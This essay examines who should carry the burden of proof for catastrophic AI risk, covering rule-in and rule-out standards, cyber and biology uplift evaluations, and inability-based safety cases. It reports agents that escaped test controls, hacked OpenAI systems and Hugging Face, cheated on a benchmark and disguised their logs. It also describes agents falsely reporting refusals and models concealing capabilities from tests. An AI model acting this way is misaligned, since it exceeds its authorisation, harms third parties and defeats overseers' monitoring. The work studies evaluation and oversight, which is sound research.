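# The burden of proof for catastrophic AI risk when evaluations lag behind capabilities

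## What the burden of proof decides

In AI safety and AI governance, the burden of proof is the duty to supply evidence about whether an AI system could cause severe harm. Whoever carries it loses if the evidence is inconclusive. If those who fear a catastrophe carry the burden, a developer may go ahead until someone shows that the danger is real. A developer that carries the burden must instead hold back or add safeguards until it has shown that the danger does not apply. Drug makers already have a duty of this kind, since they must test a new medicine before selling it.

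Researchers have argued since at least 2023 about who should carry the burden of proof for the most capable AI systems. Evaluation lag, the gap between what current models can do and what available tests can establish about them, has made the argument more pressing. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Acting too early can entrench ineffective measures, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society open to serious harm. A rule about the burden of proof determines what happens until the data are conclusive.

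### The novice and the model

A threat model is a specified path from an AI system to severe harm, stating who acts, by which steps and with which capabilities. The worry that a person with little training in biology could use an AI system to help make a biological weapon becomes a threat model once someone specifies these details. The novice would have to find and adapt a laboratory protocol, buy equipment, get past suppliers' customer checks, acquire manual skills and plan an attack. An AI system might help a great deal with one of these steps and hardly at all with another. Companies now write such paths down. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company develops risk scenarios and threat models for its most advanced systems.

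The important measure in the example is uplift, or how much more the novice achieves with the AI system than with the tools he would otherwise have. A model that repeats what any search engine finds gives him little uplift. In June 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the company's "high" risk class and feared "novice uplift" in biology unless it took countermeasures.

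A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something that a threat model requires. It seldom tests every step in the threat model. Testers may ask the model hard virology questions, or describe a failed experiment and ask what went wrong, or, at much greater expense, give novices laboratory tasks and compare those who have the model's help with those who do not. The result also depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out the model's best performance. A null result, in which the dangerous capability does not appear, can mean that the model lacks the capability or that the testers failed to elicit it.

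Developers tie evaluation results to capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, set in advance, at which they require stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists biological and chemical capabilities among three areas that the company tracks. A model reaches the "High" level in this area if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", compared with the tools available in 2021, that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. The framework defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, which probably includes a biology student but not someone with no lab experience. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the wording does not make clear whether the model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. Two people can therefore look at the same trial and disagree about whether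 the model has reached the High level.

### How much proof, and from whom

The burden of proof determines who must supply the evidence, and the standard of proof determines how strong that evidence must be. People often confuse the two, so a demand that "developers must prove safety" can sound strict even when the standard is low.

Suppose one regulator requires a developer to show that its model gives a novice no dangerous help, but accepts the model's poor score on one biology quiz as proof. The developer could meet this burden in an afternoon. A second regulator might leave the burden with outside evaluators but act on any credible sign of danger. The second regulator would restrict more models, even though the developer would have nothing to prove.

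Invented numbers can make the relation exact. Let *p* be the probability, given all the evidence, that the model provides the help the novice needs.

- If evaluators must prove danger to 90%, safeguards follow only when *p* is at least 0.9.
- If the developer must prove the absence of danger to 95%, safeguards follow unless *p* is 0.05 or less.

Whether a model with *p* between 0.05 and 0.9 is restricted then depends on who carries the burden. If both standards are lowered to "more likely than not", a model is restricted above 0.5 and unrestricted below it, whoever carries the burden, so the burden matters only when the evidence balances exactly. If the developer's standard is lowered further, so that a 30% chance of harmlessness is enough, a model at 0.6 is unrestricted when the developer carries the burden, although evaluators held to "more likely than not" would have had it restricted.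 Nobody has a trustworthy value of *p* for a real model, but even without one, these cases show that assigning the burden settles little unless the standard of proof is also specified.

### Shown, excluded or inconclusive

Either of two rules could be the default. Under a rule-in standard, a company or government acts on a threat model only after someone has shown that it is realisable. Under a rule-out standard, it acts until someone has shown that the threat model does not apply. Acting can mean strengthening safeguards, delaying a release or halting training. The comparison below assumes that both rules require strong evidence.

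| Evidence on the novice's path | Rule-in standard | Rule-out standard |
|---|---|---|
| Shown: novices succeed with the model and fail without it | Act | Act |
| Excluded: the model cannot give the help that the path requires | Do not act | Do not act |
| Inconclusive: neither of these | Do not act | Act |

The evidence might be inconclusive because a model answers expert virology questions well but gives uneven advice on failed experiments, and nobody has yet tested it with novices in a laboratory. Supporters of the rule-in and rule-out standards can agree on all of this and still disagree about whether the developer may release the model. More argument about the biology will not resolve their disagreement, because it is about what to do while the biology is unsettled.

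How often this happens depends on how well tests can rule out a capability. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) contrasts ordinary AI research, which demonstrates what a system can do, with safety research, which has to demonstrate what a system cannot be made to do. One successful trial can establish an ability, but a failed trial supports its absence only if the testers tried hard enough and in the right way. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) notes that arguments for safety nevertheless often assume that a model which does not display a capability in evaluations probably cannot cause harm with it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

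Inconclusive results have since affected model releases. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that a new model had "critical" cyber capabilities, the level above "High" in its framework. These findings do not establish that the models have the capabilities, so a strict rule-in standard would not have required any response.

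### How the dispute began

Akash Wasil (2023) raised this question early in the work on evaluations, in an April forum post titled *Reframing the burden of proof*. He objected to an assumption he saw among people who tested language models, that testers had to find evidence of danger and that everyone would treat a model as safe if they found none. He had heard people say that companies should be free to deploy a model as long as ARC Evals, an outside testing organisation, could find nothing wrong with it.

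Wasil's best reason concerns the limits of detection. Dangerous properties might emerge suddenly, or a model might have incentives to hide them, and if the evaluators carry the burden, every blind spot in their tests works in the developer's favour. He added that developers have more money, expertise and access to their own models than any auditor, so that they are better placed to produce the evidence. The potential harm, in his view, also far outweighs what the world would gain by having safe AI a few years or decades earlier. His comparison was with American drug regulation, where the company does the research and the government reviews it before the drug goes on sale. Wasil conceded that this simplified the process and did not claim better than even odds that such a regime for AI would come about. Nor did he have a finished account of what evidence of safety would look like. (The drug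 comparison has another side as well, since a regulator who asks for too much keeps useful medicines from patients.)

Later that year he and Andrea Miotti turned the objection into a proposal for the UK's AI Safety Summit. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), the current version of that 2023 paper, criticises responsible scaling policies, which are voluntary commitments in which a company uses dangerous-capability evaluations to decide when it needs more protection. Anthropic, a leading AI developer, and ARC Evals had recently proposed such policies. Miotti and Wasil argue that these policies presume an AI system is safe until auditors prove otherwise, which reverses the usual practice in high-risk industries.

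Their alternative sorts training runs by the amount of computation they use. Below a "danger threshold" nothing would change. Above it, a company could train a model only after giving a regulator affirmative evidence that the risk of extinction was acceptably low. Beyond a still higher limit, which they would first set at 10^24 arithmetic operations, only a multinational consortium could proceed. As examples of affirmative evidence they suggest that a company might show:

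- that it understands how its system reaches conclusions
- that the system cannot deceive people on its own initiative
- that breaking its safeguards would cost more than some set sum, say $100,000

The main reason they give is that extinction allows no second attempt, so a regulator cannot wait for the harm to occur before stepping in. That is hard to dispute as an argument against requiring proof of harm. It is a weaker objection to a rule-in standard that requires only proof of the capability, because a controlled trial could in principle provide that proof before anyone was harmed.

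Miotti and Wasil acknowledge the main difficulty with their position, which is that AI experts do not know how to show affirmative safety. If no company can produce the evidence, requiring it amounts to a ban above the danger threshold, at least temporarily. As a partial solution, they point to nuclear regulation, where the operator must show that a reactor keeps the added risk of cancer for nearby residents below a fixed limit, which they give as 0.1%. Such a limit defines what the operator must prove, but a standard of proof is still needed to set how confident the regulator must be in the operator's calculation. Wasil and other co-authors developed the position in *Affirmative safety* (2024), again arguing that the developer or manufacturer bears the burden in mature high-risk industries. A developer can try to meet this burden with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed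 by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting.

In *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, Luca Righetti (2024) asked what test result would persuade a chief executive to lock down a model or pause development. He went through the tests available that August and found that none would. The UK government's AI Safety Institute had found that leading models answered difficult biology questions as well as doctoral students who had an hour per question and could look things up online, but knowing facts is very different from being able to make a virus. The start-up Future House had tested models on troubleshooting laboratory protocols and found them well below the level of doctoral researchers, though the researchers could use tools and the models could not. Even a model that passed this second test might not help a beginner who did not know what to ask.

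Righetti complained that failing these tests shows a model is probably safe, but passing them doesn't show whether it is dangerous. Companies therefore respond to a pass by writing a harder test. He feared that models might match experts on every existing test as early as 2025 or 2026 while decision-makers still found the evidence too weak to justify burdensome measures.

Righetti proposed starting from a trial that would change minds and working backwards. Non-experts would try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, half of them with an AI mentor and half with only the internet. Each would have $50,000, a secure laboratory fitted out like a garage and perhaps three months, and would have to find the protocol, buy the equipment and learn the skills alone. Comparing the groups would reveal any uplift from the model, and if both did equally well, it would have added little.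 Righetti granted that the trial might prove impractical or unethical in this form. He also left open what standard of proof evaluators should apply, asking whether a success rate of 5% would justify drastic action or whether it would take 50%.

The best reason for his approach is that restrictions need justification. They cost the company money and deprive the public of the model's benefits, so a government that imposes them owes people grounds that they cannot reasonably reject. A successful trial would provide such grounds, but a suspicion might not, even if nobody has managed to dispel it.

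*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) contrasts two positions. Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to prove danger, while Miotti and Wasil want developers to prove safety. The contrast is fair, but Righetti's essay is at least partly a forecast of what it takes to persuade decision-makers, and someone who prefers a rule-out standard could want his trial just as much. The paper also quotes the UK institute's own view that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe, which is a problem for anyone who would let a developer meet its burden with null results alone.

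The dispute has since reached a wider public. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that a swarm of AI agents might take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence*, published in Homeland Security Newswire, replies from the rule-in side that we can infer little about an outcome's probability from its severity, and that analysts should examine demonstrated capability, likelihood and consequence separately. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* similarly calls for scrutiny of the actual pathways to catastrophe, though its two writers, who disclaim any special knowledge of AI, accept that the technology brings real risks.

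The historical example in the Newswire piece fits its thesis less well than it first appears. In 1942, scientists on what became the Manhattan Project asked whether an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others concluded that it could not, and the Trinity test went ahead three years later. Nobody had shown that the catastrophe was possible, yet the project's own scientists worked to rule it out, much as a rule-out standard would have required. They could do so because they had a physical theory for calculating how fast the atmosphere would lose heat. Evaluators have no comparable theory for calculating what the novice could learn from a language model.

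## Showing that a threat model is realisable

No theory predicts what people can do with a language model, so anyone trying to prove that a threat model is realisable has to rely on experiments and real events. A rule-in standard is harder to meet when the proof has to cover more of the path to harm.

### Steps, links and an actor

In *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (RAND, 2026), Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biotechnology at the American research institute, explains that a single result can establish little. Getting information out of a model is one small step in a biological attack, and attackers face technical, operational and motivational barriers throughout. Guerra says the risk is very hard to test from end to end, so researchers rely on "snapshots" of parts of it.

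A full demonstration would have to show that an attacker can complete each step with the AI system's help, and also that the steps connect. A novice who can grow cells and assemble DNA in separate exercises may still fail to make a virus, because contaminated cells or a small error in the DNA can ruin the next stage. If an attack has *n* steps, the chance that someone tries it and succeeds is

P(attempt) × P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × … × P(step *n*, given all earlier steps).

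In a hypothetical six-step attack, a novice has a 70% chance of completing each of five steps but only a 10% chance of completing the hardest. His chance of completing the whole attack is about 1.7%. An AI system that raises his chance at the hardest step to 70% raises the total to about 12%, a sevenfold uplift. If it instead made one of the easier steps certain, the total would rise only to 2.4%. Proof of uplift at one step therefore means little unless we also know how hard the other steps are.

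The same formula can make an attack look less likely than it is, because real attackers can repeat a failed step, hire help or look for another route. Someone who gets three independent tries at a step with a 70% chance of success will complete it 97% of the time.

A threat model also needs an actor who would take the steps. Experiments with volunteers cannot provide one, so researchers turn to history. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) discuss a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. They use the case to argue that safety assessments give too much weight to tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people usually acquire by doing the work. The case shows that a determined amateur may put in the effort and learn the skills. But he worked with chemicals rather than viruses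 and had no language model, so his success cannot show how much an AI system would have helped.

### From knowledge tests to simulated attacks

Evidence for a threat model generally gets stronger as it covers more of the path to harm, from knowledge tests through end-to-end simulations and human trials to real incidents. Knowledge tests are the cheapest and, for the reasons Righetti gave, establish the least. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer use them to argue strongly that the risk was low, though they were not strong evidence that the risk was high either.

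Testers have been able to go further with cyberattacks, because the steps take place on computers and a simulated network has no victims. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, first gave models separate puzzles that required finding and exploiting a weakness. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's model solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. These puzzles test skills in isolation, so AISI also built The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it.

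In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. By December AISI had moved on to a harder simulation, Zero Energy. Mathur reports the number of completed runs on it in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

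| Simulated network | Model | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 (average of 16 steps) |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 (average of 22 steps) |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11, after an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth |
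| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The results on The Last Ones show why links matter as well as steps. Claude Opus 4.6 got halfway on average and never reached the end, so a score for steps alone would have made it look closer to a successful attack than it was. Complete runs are much better evidence, but they only show that a model can attack an easy target. The network had no active defenders and lacked defensive tools that real companies often have, and models were not penalised for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI had also told the models to attack and given them access to the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once inside, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

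Zero Energy removed some of these doubts. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in, so the models had to find routes that its designers had not intended. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months building the simulation and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours. There were still no human defenders, and AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards. A configuration mistake also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had planned, although they had no login credentials.

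AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling" on what the models can do. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns against reading it as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. He says it is also not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. These judgements are compatible, because the models may well be able to do more than they did in this network, and a network with people watching it may well be harder to take over. Haigh also thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. For companies with poor defences and nobody on watch, the simulation therefore comes fairly close to demonstrating that someone with such a model could take over the network from inside.

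AISI switched off the safeguards for its test, and whether that matters depends on who is using the model. An ordinary customer would have to get past them. But Guerra's team at RAND found that removing the safeguards from open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, was cheap and almost trivial. The two Astra models are not open-weight, so the missing safeguards are a stronger objection to the test today than they will be once downloadable models have caught up. The Jakarta Post mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. These attacks show that there is a motive to use AI in this way, but not how much the AI contributed.

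### Novices in a laboratory

Making a virus requires physical laboratory work as well as information, so a computer simulation cannot test every step a novice would have to take. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the largest public trial of how much language models help novices with such laboratory work. Luca Righetti, one of the senior authors, had called for such an experiment in 2024.

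The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, most of them undergraduates, who had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Everyone first received four hours of training in using language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet.

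The participants worked alone on five tasks that together model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of goals but no protocols, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged their samples did not know which group had produced them.

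The trial's preregistered main outcome was completion of three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless laboratory virus. Four of the 77 participants with models completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62).

A ratio of 1 would mean that the models made no difference. The interval contains the ratios that fit the data reasonably well, which range from the models cutting a novice's chance of success by three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. If 66 of every 1,000 novices succeed with the internet alone, as in this trial, about 16 to 172 might succeed with a model. Three more finishers in the model group would have raised the ratio from 0.79 to about 1.4.

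The result therefore does not show uplift, because the difference favoured the group without models and could easily have arisen by chance. It also does not exclude uplift, because a doubling of the success rate lies well inside the interval. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. They later estimated that, because so few people finished in either group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

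Their other results suggest that models may help modestly. In the model group, 68.8% of participants succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The share of participants reaching each intermediate step was higher in the model group for 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In an analysis added afterwards, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that models raise success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, but the interval, 0.74 to 2.62, again includes no effect. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

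Even a clear success would have left parts of the threat model unproved, because participants did not have to buy materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks as separate exercises rather than as one continuous project. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, since newer models and more practised users might do better.

How far the result applies to newer models depends on why the novices failed. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks from the DNA assembly task and found that many participants had requested several fragments and then used the wrong ones. The original analysis had suggested that most lacked manual skill, because 56 participants in the model group requested the right fragments but only 12 produced the right result. In their last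 attempts, however, 27 people used a wrong combination and four more used the wrong method, which left 29 who could have succeeded. The success rate at the manual stage could therefore have been as high as 12 out of 29, or 41%.

Rodriguez and colleagues trace much of the failure to bad advice from the models, including mistakes that they say 2026 models no longer make. This is a good reason to expect more uplift in a new trial, but nobody has yet shown that the improved advice helps more novices finish. The finding is weaker as proof of uplift because the people who chose the right fragments may also have been better at lab work, in which case 41% overstates how the rest would have done with better advice.

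### The Hugging Face incident

An incident that came to light in July 2026 provided a kind of evidence that no simulation could. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company was testing the cyber skills of its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, with weaker safeguards than it uses for its public products. The agents got around the controls that separated them from the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and then into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they obtained limited private data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alarm three days later, and on 20 July the company connected the alarm to the intrusion.

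Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI had given them a very difficult test of 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets and may not have regarded this as cheating. According to OpenAI's August account, however, most of the agents had already obtained the correct answers by cheating, but believed that the automatic grader would also check how they had reached them. The grader did not check this, and the break-in did not improve their scores. OpenAI also quotes one agent's reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and could be risky.

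The incident shows that agents can act outside their authorisation against a real company, in large numbers, with no human directing them. OpenAI had set most of them to work separately, yet they found a way to exchange messages and divide up the work. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour and found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack. If the threat model is that agents escape from a test and compromise another company, the incident fully demonstrates it, because the agents themselves carried out every step in order.

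A catastrophe would have required the agents to keep running after people discovered them, resist attempts to stop them and gain control of something on which many lives depend. None of this happened in the incident, and OpenAI was able to halt the test and quarantine the model mainly responsible. It reported no effect on its customers' data or on its services. The evidence also suggests that the agents were trying to pass a test rather than do damage. This is only partly reassuring, because that aim was enough to lead to the break-in, but the incident does not show whether agents would pursue an aim that required harming people.

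The independent evidence also has a gap. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The agents went on to attack OpenAI's own networks until 19 July, and for that later period the public depends largely on the company's own account.

There is no comparable incident for biological weapons. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* notes that there is no public evidence of an AI agent independently starting a weapons project, obtaining biological materials, running unsupervised experiments to create a dangerous biological agent or releasing a pathogen. Its argument is about AI agents acting alone, so it does not settle whether a model has ever usefully helped a human attacker.

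### Working backwards from extinction

The Hugging Face agents took what could be the first steps towards a much larger disaster. In May 2025, RAND researchers had started with the final outcome, asking in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* whether AI could cause human extinction even if it had dangerous means at its disposal. Michael Vermeer, one of the researchers, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that their hypothesis was that there is no scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and that they then looked for one that would prove them wrong.

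They worked through three scenarios, for which ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* gives the verdicts:

- **Nuclear war:** an unlikely route to extinction, even with AI's involvement.
- **Engineered pathogens:** a bigger threat than either of the others.
- **Malicious geoengineering:** also unlikely to end in extinction through climate change.

The report concludes that human extinction through AI is possible but would be extremely difficult to bring about. Even a disease that killed 99.99% of eight billion people would leave 800,000 alive. According to The Sociable, the report also finds that AI could cause considerable devastation if people programmed it to do so and gave it access to critical systems and the power to make decisions.

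The starting hypothesis puts the burden of proof on those who fear extinction. It is retained if nobody can describe a conclusive threat, even though "possible but extremely difficult" does not rule the threat out. Someone who started from the opposite hypothesis, that at least one route to extinction exists, could take the same finding on pathogens as a reason to keep precautions in place. The study is also a poor basis for dismissing catastrophic risk in general, because a nuclear war that left survivors would not count as extinction by RAND's test but would still be among the worst events in history.

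### Whether proof can come before the harm

The more of a threat model a demonstration covers, the more it resembles the harm. A test that included a dangerous pathogen, a hostile actor and a release would be an attack. The main objection to requiring proof by demonstration is therefore that conclusive proof might not exist until the catastrophe happens. Safe substitutes such as a harmless virus or a simulated network help, but they leave out the steps and motives that a strict rule-in standard would require someone to prove.

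Supporters of the rule-in standard can reply that precursors and near misses come before a catastrophe. The Hugging Face incident is a good example for them. It did limited damage, OpenAI calls it a "warning shot", and it had precursors. An agent left its first message for other agents on 12 May, two months before the break-in. Two weeks after that message, another agent gained unintended access to the internet. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage in one of OpenAI's internal services.

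But these signs did not prevent the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several of them or failed to act on them. One of its teams had noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled the July outage did not know what this meant. They repaired the service, the tests resumed, and within days the agents were inside Hugging Face. A precursor can serve as proof only if someone is looking for it, understands it and has the authority to stop the work. Agreeing beforehand which signs will count also helps, since otherwise people can argue after every near miss about whether it was serious.

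Precursors may also be brief or hard to see. On The Last Ones, AISI saw partial success before complete success, with one model getting halfway and another finishing three runs in ten. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol never finished and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run that went to completion, so there were no occasional successes to serve as a warning. METR and Redwood found that some of the Hugging Face agents had disguised their actions in the records of their work. They did this to fool the automatic grader, but the same records could also mislead a human investigator.

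The reply from precursors is therefore stronger for some threat models than for others. Cyberattacks vary in size, and small ones will probably continue to show what larger ones could do. A contagious pathogen gives fewer chances to learn, because the first successful release could spread before anyone traced its origin. So far, the only public precursors on the novice's path are high scores on knowledge tests and an inconclusive laboratory trial. Anyone who also requires a near miss would have to wait for a failed attack that investigators discover and trace to a model's help.

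## Ruling a capability out

A developer that carries the burden of proof has to prove a negative. Developers usually try to do this with an inability argument, which is an argument that a model cannot cause a particular harm because it lacks an ability the harm requires. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) observed in *Safety case template for frontier AI* that developers largely relied on such arguments, sometimes without spelling them out, when assuring people that their models were safe.

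### The premises of an inability argument

In its simplest form, the argument has three premises:

1. The harm requires capability C.
2. If the model had C, the tests would reveal it.
3. C did not appear in the tests.

The three premises together entail that the model lacks C and cannot cause the harm, so anyone who doubts that conclusion has to doubt a premise. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out what a developer would have to show to defend such an argument. The argument has to hold even if someone removes every safeguard and publishes the model. The paper compares it to arguing that a diamond is safe because the would-be robber is an infant who cannot walk yet.

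To support premise 1, testers list the ways a user or the model itself could cause the harm, and identify what each requires. If they miss one, the premise fails. For example, if a developer tests whether its model can write a laboratory protocol, but a novice mostly needs help with failed experiments, a poor protocol score rules out very little. Clymer and colleagues ask that testers be about as good at finding routes to harm as the people who might misuse the model, but don't expect their list to be complete.

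Goemans and colleagues shorten the list of attacks by starting with the easiest. In their cyber example, the developer has to show that its model cannot help a technical non-expert find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. If the model cannot help with the least demanding attack, it is unlikely to help with harder ones. This works for familiar kinds of attack. For kinds nobody has thought of, they propose monitoring after release, which can produce evidence only once the model is in use.

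Premise 2 depends partly on the choice of task. As *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out, testers cannot watch an amateur try to build a bioweapon with AI, but they can check whether a model helps him pass a multiple-choice test on making a pathogen. Failing such a proxy task helps rule out the capability only if anyone who could do the real task could also do the proxy. Easy tasks, such as the biology quizzes Righetti discussed, are therefore the most useful for ruling a capability out, as long as models still fail them.

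The other part of premise 2 is elicitation. Clymer and colleagues recommend fine-tuning, which here means further training on examples of people completing the task. A model that still fails after this training probably lacks the ability. But the training can go wrong, the examples may be too few, or the model may be able to do the task in a way the examples do not show. A sufficiently advanced model might even resist the training. Clymer and colleagues say researchers do not yet understand well when fine-tuning can be trusted.

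Premise 3 depends on how testers score the results. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) ran AI agents in a simulated business system and compared its database before and after each run. Agents from one model family made a change that required prior approval, then reported that they had refused to make it. A grader who read only the transcripts would have recorded a safe refusal.

Clymer and colleagues add that the inability has to last as long as the model is in use. Users may find better scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it tools and lets it work in steps. If they can download the model, they can also train it further. A developer that cannot recall its model therefore has to rule out the capability both in the model as tested and in whatever users might later build from it.

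Occasionally a developer can rule out a capability without testing for it. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) gives the trivial example of GPT-2, an early language model. We know from its design and training data that it cannot process audio. Nobody can similarly conclude from a current model's design that it cannot help a novice make a virus.

### Lower bounds and safety margins

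In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute dispute premise 2, arguing that tests can establish lower bounds on a model's capabilities but not upper bounds. When a model fails a test, testers have no principled way to tell whether it could have done better.

One example is CyberSecEval 2, a set of hacking tests from Meta. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of its buffer overflows, flaws that let an attacker write data where a program does not expect it. With better scaffolding from a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several attempts.

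*Frontier Lag* (2026) reports that, on certain tasks for AI agents, METR found larger differences in performance between elicitation methods than between one model and the next. A claim about what a model can do therefore applies only to one test configuration unless it explains how testers elicited the capability.

The preprint *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) calls it "a commonplace" that tests give only a lower bound on a model's capability, and tries to prove this for models that conceal what they can do. Suppose a model can tell apart every pair of inputs that its evaluator can. It then has the information it needs to answer exactly as a weaker model would, and if it did, no test of behaviour could distinguish the two. Anyone who concludes from behaviour alone that a model lacks a capability must therefore assume that the model is cooperating. The proof shows that perfect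 concealment is possible in principle, but not whether a particular model could work out which answers to give, or would give them if it could.

How much these limits matter depends on the threat model. Barnett and Thiergart accept that testers could in principle assess misuse, because they only have to be better than attackers at drawing out a model's abilities. Testers can have advantages over attackers, such as access to a version of the model without safety training. Testers can probably outdo an amateur, but perhaps not a government, and they lose most of their advantage if someone steals or publishes the model. Barnett and Thiergart think it extremely likely that current evaluations still miss important threats. They are more pessimistic about AI systems that act on their own, since such a system might use abilities that no human tester had been able to draw out.

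The best reply is that a developer does not need an exact upper bound if its model is far enough from being dangerous. Clymer and colleagues call this demonstrating a margin of safety. Testers give the model easier versions of the dangerous task until they find one it can do, and the margin is the difference in difficulty between that version and a real attack. If the model scores zero on every task, *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* suggests breaking the tasks into smaller steps. A model that can complete none of the steps is further from danger than one that can complete all but the last, though both score zero on the whole task.

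The reply works for weak models. Clymer and colleagues think it unlikely that GPT-2 could cause a catastrophe, and it is hard to imagine scaffolding that would change this. For stronger models, whether it works depends on the margin between the test score and the danger threshold. If Meta had set a threshold of 50% on its buffer-overflow tests, GPT-4 Turbo's score of 5% would have looked safe, but better scaffolding would have raised it above the threshold without any change to the model. A margin is convincing only if it is larger than the gain that better elicitation could bring, and testers can estimate that gain only from past cases such as this one.

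Clear failure on easy tasks is also better evidence that a model lacks a capability than a low score on hard ones. Barnett and Thiergart warn that a model that narrowly fails every component of a dangerous task might pick up what it lacks from material in its prompt. The margin of failure shrinks as models improve, and none is left on the quick biology tests that Anthropic's models now mostly pass. Clymer and colleagues rate the inability argument as potentially strong but poor at scaling, because a system that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities.

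### What zero harmful answers prove

Even perfect elicitation would leave a statistical problem, because testers can only run a limited number of trials. Suppose that each trial has a probability *p* of producing a harmful answer and that the trials are independent. The probability that *n* trials produce no harmful answer is then

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

A high value of *p* would make such a clean result surprising. To find the 95% upper bound, we look for the value of *p* at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

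(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

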